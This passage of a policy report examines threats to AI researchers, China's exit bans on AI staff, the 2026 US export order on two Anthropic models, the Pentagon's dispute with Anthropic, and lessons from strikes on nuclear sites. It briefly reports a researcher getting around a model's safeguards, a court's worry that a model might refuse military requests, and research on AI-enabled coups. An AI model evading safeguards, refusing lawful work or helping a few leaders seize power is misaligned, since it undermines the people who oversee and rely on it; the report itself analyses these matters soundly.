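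Iran's enrichment programme grew despite the early killings. It had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. After Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20% and restrict inspections. Iran reached 60% the following April, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to that level.

Zarka said that losing so many experts at once would set Iran back by years. Several of the dead mattered much more for designing a weapon than for enriching uranium, so the centrifuge figures don't show that he was wrong. Fear may also have kept students out of the field, and hunting for informers takes time. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, replied that the blueprints would survive and that a new generation of PhD students could work from them. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because sanctions, sabotage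 and bombing also affected the programme in those years. The killings clearly didn't stop enrichment, but they may have delayed work on a weapon by an unknown amount.

The damage to inspection is easier to see. Iran accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, which the agency denied, and never let inspectors interview Fakhrizadeh. An AI agreement would also rely on staff interviews, and a government will be reluctant to hand over a list of its researchers if it thinks the list could be used to target them.

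### What has happened to AI staff

The table grades the public cases by the evidence for them. "Established" means police records, a published law or similar evidence supports the event, while "alleged" covers accusations by prosecutors and reports from unnamed officials. "Feared" means people worry about it but there is no known case.

| Event | Grade | Connection with AI secrets |
|---|---|---|
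| Abduction of an AI researcher for secrets | Feared | Would be direct |
| Firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, April 2026 | Attack established, suspect's guilt alleged | None known, he apparently feared AI |
| Shot fired outside the same house two days later | Alleged | None known |
| Threats against Anthropic staff, 2026 | Established | None known, several were personal grievances |
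| Physical attempts to obtain Anthropic's secrets | Stated by the company, without details | Direct |
| Russian surveillance of a Californian defence company's staff | Alleged | None known, the stated motive is Ukraine |
| Chinese exit bans to protect technology | Rules established | Direct, but aimed at China's own citizens |
| Travel approval for Chinese AI staff and relatives | Alleged | Direct |
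| Founders of the start-up Manus kept in China | Alleged, by several consistent reports | Indirect, through a foreign takeover |

The most serious violence was at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the gate, and guards put out the fire before anyone was hurt, according to Thubron in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*. Two days later a passenger in a car appeared to fire at the house. Police arrested two people in the second case for negligent discharge of a gun, a much less serious accusation than attempted murder.

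Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson over the firebomb. He has pleaded not guilty, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. His online essays warned that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). He had also posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group. Someone with that motive wants AI work to stop, so better secrecy would not deter him.

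The threats against Anthropic staff have also had little to do with espionage. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes police records of several. A rejected or aggrieved job applicant threatened employees' children, for example, and a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would bring a pistol to the office. Liferaft, which sells threat monitoring and protection to large firms, counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February, though the number fell somewhat in June. Most online threats never lead to an attack.

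Anthropic has also disclosed what may have been attempted spying. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that the company, in papers for its stock-market listing, said it had experienced "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means". The company didn't say who was responsible, or whether anyone had approached an employee. A physical attempt could be as minor as a stranger walking into an office.

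The case that most resembles a state preparing to pressure technology workers has no stated link to AI. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced the indictment of a Russian man for stalking employees of an unnamed technology and defence company in Palo Alto on Russia's behalf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026), FBI agents found ten employees' addresses and profiles of at least three, with relatives' names and notes on each person's strengths and weaknesses. Such information could help someone recruit or intimidate an employee. Prosecutors say Russia was interested in the company because it helps Ukraine. If the allegations are true, a government wanting AI secrets could target employees of a nearby AI laboratory in the same way.

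China's limits on its own AI specialists affect far more people than any of these cases. Since 15 September 2026, new rules have let the authorities bar citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warns that officials can define such terms vaguely and change them easily.

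Months earlier, Chinese officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval to go abroad, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long treated nuclear scientists this way, but extending the practice to private companies was new. Officials later told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to similar sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Because a person whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come back, the policy puts pressure on executives through their relatives even if officials never threaten anyone.

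A government can trap people over a business dispute, as China reportedly did with two founders of the AI company Manus. The founders had moved the company from China to Singapore and sold it to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned two of them to Beijing, questioned them about investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, and that the two could still travel within China.

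In April China ordered the companies to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Beijing then planned to lift the founders' travel ban, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese summary of a later Financial Times report. If these reports are right, the authorities got what they wanted without bringing charges.

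Beijing also fears what others might do to its specialists. A government has little need to kidnap a traveller it can arrest on legal grounds, and in 2025 Beijing advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials feared leaks, and also feared that Washington might detain executives as bargaining chips. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. China detained two Canadians days later, and all three went home in September 2021.

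### Why criminals kidnap cryptocurrency holders

Criminals already kidnap people to extract one kind of secret, the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. CertiK, a cryptocurrency security company, verified 72 physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders worldwide in 2025, up from 41 the year before. About a third were kidnappings. France had 19 of the attacks, including the kidnapping of David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys. His captors cut off one of his fingers before police freed him. The true totals are probably higher, because some victims don't report attacks.

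A cryptocurrency key is a short secret that works for whoever has it. A thief can check within minutes whether it is genuine and move the money at once, and no bank can reverse the payment. The thief then no longer needs the victim.

A captor would need months, thousands of chips and a capable team to get value out of an AI researcher's expertise. Captors who know less than their prisoner can't easily tell whether the advice is good or whether the prisoner is working slowly on purpose. The employer would notice the absence and could warn the police and change its plans. Ordinary criminals would have much more reason to kidnap AI executives and well-paid researchers for ransom than for secrets.

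An employee's login that could unlock a model's weights by itself would resemble a cryptocurrency key, because someone could force the employee to hand over the model in an afternoon. Companies can remove most of this danger by requiring more than one person for access. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required a second person's approval for access to its weights, and cryptocurrency firms use accounts that need several keys for the same reason. The protection works best if outsiders know about it, since an attacker who wrongly thinks one person is enough may still try to coerce an employee.

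### When a government might choose kidnapping

Governments and companies that want expertise can usually hire it. Google recruited several executives from the coding company Windsurf in 2025 through a $2.4 billion deal, according to Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026). The same article reports that, according to prosecutors, a Saudi royal urged the engineer in the OpenAI recording case to come home, and the engineer replied that he wouldn't leave until his company shares vested. An employee who moves willingly brings years of experience and keeps working, and competing job offers don't cause a diplomatic crisis.

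Hacking is also much quieter than kidnapping. Suppose that a secret is worth V to a government, and that hacking costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. Suppose that kidnapping someone produces useful knowledge only one time in five, and that half the time other countries find out and respond with sanctions costing $1 billion. The expected gains are then

hacking: 0.5V − $10 million

kidnapping: 0.2V − $500 million

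If hackers have a 50% chance of success, hacking is the better choice whatever the secret is worth. If stronger security cuts that chance to 5%, kidnapping becomes the better choice only when the secret is worth more than about $3.3 billion. The model in the earlier example would have cost less than $700 million to train. These probabilities and costs are invented, and they leave out any moral objection, but they show why well-guarded weights wouldn't make kidnapping attractive unless the stakes were also very high.

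In a short race, the stakes could become high enough for a government to kidnap or coerce researchers. A government that expected a lead of a few months to be decisive might not have time to recruit people, and it might care little about sanctions that would take effect after it had won. It could also be wrong about how decisive the lead would be, just as the Americans were wrong about how much progress Heisenberg had made.

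If tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, as Scher and colleagues estimate, capturing or killing ten of them would barely slow the field. It could matter much more if only one small team understood a new method. As AI systems do more of the research, more of the valuable knowledge will be in the weights and less in people's heads. Most researchers would then be less attractive targets, but the few who can grant access to the weights would become more attractive. Laboratories can reduce this risk by spreading knowledge and authority among more people, although more people would then have something to leak.

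### Guarding people without confining them

AI companies mostly protect staff with ordinary corporate security. According to Lin, Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 on protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million on its president, Daniela Amodei. Meta spent about $25 million on Mark Zuckerberg, including private flights. The measures are more modest for everyone else. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic tells employees about new threats and keeps track of people who have behaved worryingly, and that AI companies increasingly discourage staff from wearing company logos in public.

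This spending protects famous people more than technical experts. A chief executive is an obvious target for an angry stranger, but a foreign government seeking a training method might prefer to target an engineer few people have heard of. Giving every such engineer a bodyguard would be expensive, and few would want to live that way. Home surveillance and drivers also reduce the privacy of the people they protect and their families.

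A government can protect scientists more cheaply by forbidding them to travel, but then it is hard to tell protection from captivity. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report by The Information that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. In the same article, Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues that restricting skilled people will harm China more than its tighter controls on money leaving the country. Even if the policy keeps today's experts in China, it could lead ambitious engineers to avoid strategically important jobs or to go abroad early in their careers, before anyone considers them important.

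The United States tried something similar with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California. In 1950 it withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of communist sympathies. When he tried to leave for China, officials briefly jailed him and kept him in the country under surveillance for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. There is little evidence that he had planned to work against the United States before it detained him.

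Confining researchers would also weaken an AI agreement, because inspectors would depend partly on whistleblowers. Researchers are much less likely to report a secret project if they need official permission to travel and their relatives could lose permission too. Even a narrow travel rule, limited to named jobs and open to appeal, would leave researchers with some fear of reporting. Governments that want their rivals to trust staff interviews would have to let the people interviewed leave the country with their families.

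## When a government takes control of AI at home

A government that stops its AI researchers from travelling is treating their knowledge partly as its own. The United States went much further with atomic energy in 1946, when it took ownership of the material, the plants and the information. No government has done this with AI, but in 2026 the US government shut off two of Anthropic's models and threatened to force the company to supply the military. Officials often talk about AI as if it were a weapon, so their laws and orders are better evidence than their words of whether they mean to take it over.

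### How the United States took over atomic energy

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country and of every plant that could make it, except small research facilities. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

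The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about making bombs, producing fissile material and using it for power. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone created it, whereas a document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. It stayed secret until the commission decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

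The government's takeover of nuclear technology was easy because it already owned nearly everything. The army had paid for Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and companies such as General Electric only ran plants under contract. Shareholders didn't lose a business, and customers didn't lose a product, since the government was the only buyer of bombs. The scientists had worked under military security for years. Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and hardly anyone proposed leaving the field to private firms.

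The government's full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb, Britain was building a nuclear power station, and American companies wanted to build reactors of their own. A second Atomic Energy Act, passed that year, let these companies own reactors under licence and see restricted data after security checks. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

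Unlike nuclear technology, AI was built and sold to the public by private companies before governments took much interest, so a takeover now would take something away from investors and users. Born secrecy would also be hard to impose on AI because so many of its methods have already been published. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

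The secrecy rules still affect AI in one respect, because the government applies them even to weapon designs that people work out for themselves. A model that pieced together such a design could in principle produce restricted data. Since 2024 Anthropic has had the agency that maintains American warheads test its models for such knowledge, because a private company can't easily assess this alone.

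### The steps from testing to ownership

Short of ownership, a government can choose among several weaker forms of control.

| Step | Legal power in the United States | Use on AI up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | No law requires it, but an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to take part | Voluntary tests |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chips since 2022, two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
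| Limits on who may use a model | The same Act, through licences and exemptions | One Anthropic model, for approved American institutions |
| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026, not carried out |
| Direct control or ownership | No law for AI | None |

President Trump signed the executive order on testing on 2 June 2026. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how such a system could become compulsory. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to train a model and to release it. Nuclear operators already have to make a similar safety case before they build a power station. Governments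 could enforce the AI rules by refusing advanced chips to companies that didn't comply.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's separate power to collect information when he ordered developers to report large training runs. No president has used the Act to make a developer supply a model.

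It is unclear whether the Act would work for that purpose, and no court has settled the question for AI. Under the regulations, a supplier can normally refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants a product the supplier doesn't offer. An AI company could argue that its limits on military use are regular terms, and that a model retrained to refuse less is a new product. The government could reply that it only wants the model it already has. The Commerce Department can also override these exceptions.

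A president who wanted to take ownership of an AI laboratory would almost certainly need Congress to authorise it. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and in June the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law had authorised the seizure.

The constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That is about as much as the United States spends on defence in a year, and roughly 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The government could spend less by taking control of a company without buying it, as it did with the private railways. It ran them from the end of 1917 until 1920, paid their owners a guaranteed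 rent, and handed them back.

The US government has no known stake in a frontier AI laboratory. Its closest recent step towards ownership was in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board.

### The export order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the more powerful, and only vetted partners could use it. Fable 5 was a version with tighter safeguards, released to the public three days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

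The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and another to stop exports that might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department had never treated access to a model as an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is more surprised that the government applied these rules to an online service than that software can be controlled. He warns that a series of such orders could become a general policy without public consultation.

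The letter didn't explain the danger. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed on the warning. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised the matter. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a mistake.

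The government soon backed down. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to Accascina, about a hundred institutions were approved, all of them American. Four days later the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

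For those four days, officials in Washington decided which institutions could use one of the world's most powerful models. This was closer to the licensing of 1954 than to the ownership of 1946, because Anthropic kept the model and the government approved its customers. The order took effect the same evening, without a new law or a court hearing, which shows how quickly a government can act when a company runs a model on its own servers.

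The order also hurt the government and its allies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, lost access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for danger, also lost access.

Meanwhile, another developer had agreed to show its new models to the government and release them first to a small group of partners. It agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's confidence.

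### What the head of the NSA said about Mythos

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner argued for compulsory testing before release. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. People who want governments to take AI more seriously often cite this remark, but there is no public record of Rudd making it.

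The closest thing to official confirmation is a weaker claim from an unnamed US official, who said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, in a test that intelligence agencies ran with Anthropic. The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment.

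*The Economist* helped to spread the quotation in an article by Shashank Joshi. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi later said that readers shouldn't take it literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result had surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Miotti nevertheless wrote in *Persuasion*, an online magazine, that Rudd had "confirmed" it.

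Finding a flaw is only the first step in breaking into a system, and the testers had permission and perhaps inside knowledge. Even so, a model that finds flaws in classified networks within hours is valuable to an intelligence agency and dangerous if a rival has it. So even the weaker account is enough to explain why the government wanted to use Mythos and keep it from foreigners.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

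The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Its contract with Anthropic barred it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that work without human control. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI could do.

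According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

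Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth's two threats imply opposite views of Anthropic, as a supplier the country can't do without and as a security risk. Judge Rita Lin used this contradiction as evidence against the government. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because either would have punished Anthropic for refusing. The government also had little reason to seize the company, because it could buy from competitors. Four American AI companies, including Anthropic, had signed military contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.

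On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the government had misused a law meant for suppliers that an adversary might sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no secret way into Claude once the military had installed it.

Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington on 25 September. The Pentagon had also relied on a different law, under which the risk can come from "any person" rather than an adversary. Two of the three judges held that the company's intentions therefore didn't matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they noted that Claude had refused some requests at another agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. They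 thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

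In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping contractors from using Claude in their civilian business.

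### A voluntary accord and a new official

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal checks on their models, risk assessments and outside reviews. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord appears to have no legal force, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

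Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the head of the consumer-protection and competition agency, the Pentagon's technology chief and the official who runs the civil service. The group will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Nothing in its published tasks suggests preparation for a takeover, even though the country's intelligence chief is in charge.

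The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and how the government should respond. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a charter focused on making better use of existing powers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton calls superintelligence "a national security issue" but rejects a pause. He compares his approach to early aviation policy, which promoted both flying and safety in an industry that remained mostly private.

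In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's nuclear industry. Eighty years later, the equivalent step on AI was an unenforceable promise and a request for a report.

### China's hold over its laboratories

China's government has more power over its AI companies than the American government has over Anthropic. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules let the government block a release, but officials use them largely to control political content, and models that the public can't use are exempt.

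China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition private property when it mobilises for defence. The state can also gain influence over a company by buying a small stake. In 2021 a state investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops some of China's most popular AI models.

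The Chinese government has influenced company decisions, for example by having the sale of Manus undone and restricting AI specialists' travel. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. According to the report, DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, the government's influence over DeepSeek's choices wasn't enough to make Huawei's chips work for training.

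China has not taken over its AI laboratories the way the United States took over atomic energy. Alibaba and DeepSeek remain private companies, and they publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, including the American military. A government that regarded those models as weapons would be unlikely to allow this. But Chinese law would make a later takeover easier, because no independent court could block it. Outsiders might also learn of it late, since China could run a secret project inside a company that kept selling ordinary products.

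### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known prediction of a takeover came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the US government to be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies might join more or less willingly, on terms like those between the Pentagon and its aircraft manufacturers, without the government needing to nationalise them formally. He also expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

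Aschenbrenner thought that private companies couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that weapons as powerful as superintelligence should be under a military chain of command. He also argued that a project with a secure lead could slow down to deal with safety problems without being overtaken, whereas competing companies could not.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as humans at all cognitive tasks. It wanted the programme to have top priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act. A year later, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. But the Genesis Mission uses AI and the national laboratories' data to speed up scientific research, and it leaves the frontier companies in private hands.

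The security argument for merging companies' AI work into a single national project is fairly strong, because a spy needs to get into only one of several companies that hold similar secrets. Suppose there are five such companies, each with a 20% chance of losing its secrets to a spy in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Merging the companies would make theft more likely only if the single project's annual risk exceeded 67%, more than three times the risk at one company. These percentages are invented, though, and a national project would attract more determined spies and put everything worth stealing in one place. Insiders could also spy on it, as Fuchs and Hall did on the Manhattan Project.

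Critics are more worried about how rivals would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that such a project would be too large to hide and could provoke China into sabotaging it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, and a mistake by the winner could be catastrophic for everyone.

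Another objection is that a coup would be more likely to succeed if one project held all the best AI systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few leaders seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, who have often refused to take part in coups.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this objection. Anthropic could refuse to support mass surveillance because it was a private company with its own contract and could go to court. The staff of a government project could resign or complain, but no separate company could refuse. Supporters can reply that elected leaders have a better claim than company executives to decide how the military uses AI. That reply holds only if courts and legislators can find out what the project is doing, which born secrecy would make harder.

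As a compromise, Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot, gradually take over other frontier training and eventually seek agreements with rival states. He expects it to be more secure than separate companies and more legitimate than a purely American project. But his plan depends on allies trusting the US government with the technology, and the June order cut them off from Anthropic's best model without warning.

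### Whether governments want to use AI, deny it or stop it

A government might take control of AI to use it, to deny it to others, or to stop anyone from building it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 served the first two purposes for nuclear weapons, since the United States continued making bombs and kept the secrets to itself.

The American government's actions in 2026 also fit the first two. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and it kept negotiating for a contract after announcing the ban. The June order was meant to deny Mythos and Fable to foreigners. It also cut off American customers, but only as a side effect, and it didn't stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models. According to Straight Arrow News, the company had finished testing a successor to Mythos while the order was still in force.

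Neither government has acted as if it wanted to stop developing AI. Clayton rejects a pause, and Beijing encourages its companies to catch up. This matters for any agreement, because a government that wants to use AI and deny it to others has a reason to limit its rivals but not itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work despite such motives because the five nuclear powers gave up little by signing it, whereas a limit on frontier AI would most restrict the two countries that have it.

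The 2026 acts therefore suggest that laboratories will remain private under growing government influence, with the military as a demanding customer and officials able to restrict foreign access when they are alarmed. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true by its deadline, the end of 2028. The United States could change course quickly after an attack that made AI's military value as obvious as Hiroshima made the atomic bomb's.

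A full takeover would probably require Congress to pass a law and would be easy to notice. Earlier steps might attract less attention. The government could require security clearances for research jobs, issue a Defense Production Act order for computing power, or take custody of a model's weights. A rival that noticed several of these steps at once would have to decide whether they were security improvements or the start of a military project.

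## When a government attacks a rival's AI

A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI could try to wreck the rival's project first. Strategists call this a preventive strike, because it aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later rather than to stop an imminent attack. No government is known to have made a preventive strike on a frontier AI laboratory, but several have made them on nuclear plants. Some researchers think that threatening to do the same to AI projects could keep the peace.

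### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The attack closed off that route, so Iraq's leaders turned to enriching uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. By a widely quoted count, Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the next ten years. They worked on the enrichment programme that inspectors found after the Gulf War, by which time Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

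Defenders of the attack reply that without it Iraq might have had a plutonium bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Iraq would have had to divert the plutonium from a reactor where French technicians worked and IAEA inspectors visited, which would have been hard to hide. There is no agreed estimate of how long the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb, and it may even have brought one closer.

Israel's next strike, on 6 September 2007, worked better. It hit a nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert, which American officials said North Korea had helped build. Syria is not known to have tried again. It relied on foreign help and had few nuclear engineers who could start over. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate.

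Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, was a quieter attack that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. American officials told the *New York Times* that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack, and that the worm may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran could fix.

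In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft then dropped 14 of their heaviest conventional bombs on two enrichment plants. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated". In an early assessment that leaked within days, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer check its stock of 60% enriched uranium, which was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

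| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor destroyed before use | Disputed, possibly none | A larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor destroyed near completion | Apparently permanent | No known second attempt |
| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Little or none, up to two years | Iran replaced them and expanded |
| Iran, June 2025 | Main enrichment sites | A few months to two years | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |

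The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time in a full-scale war. By early April the war had killed more than 1,340 people, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (News, 2026). Such a war is a poor guide to what a limited strike can do. But if the earlier strikes had really obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, the two governments would have had one less reason to fight eight months later.

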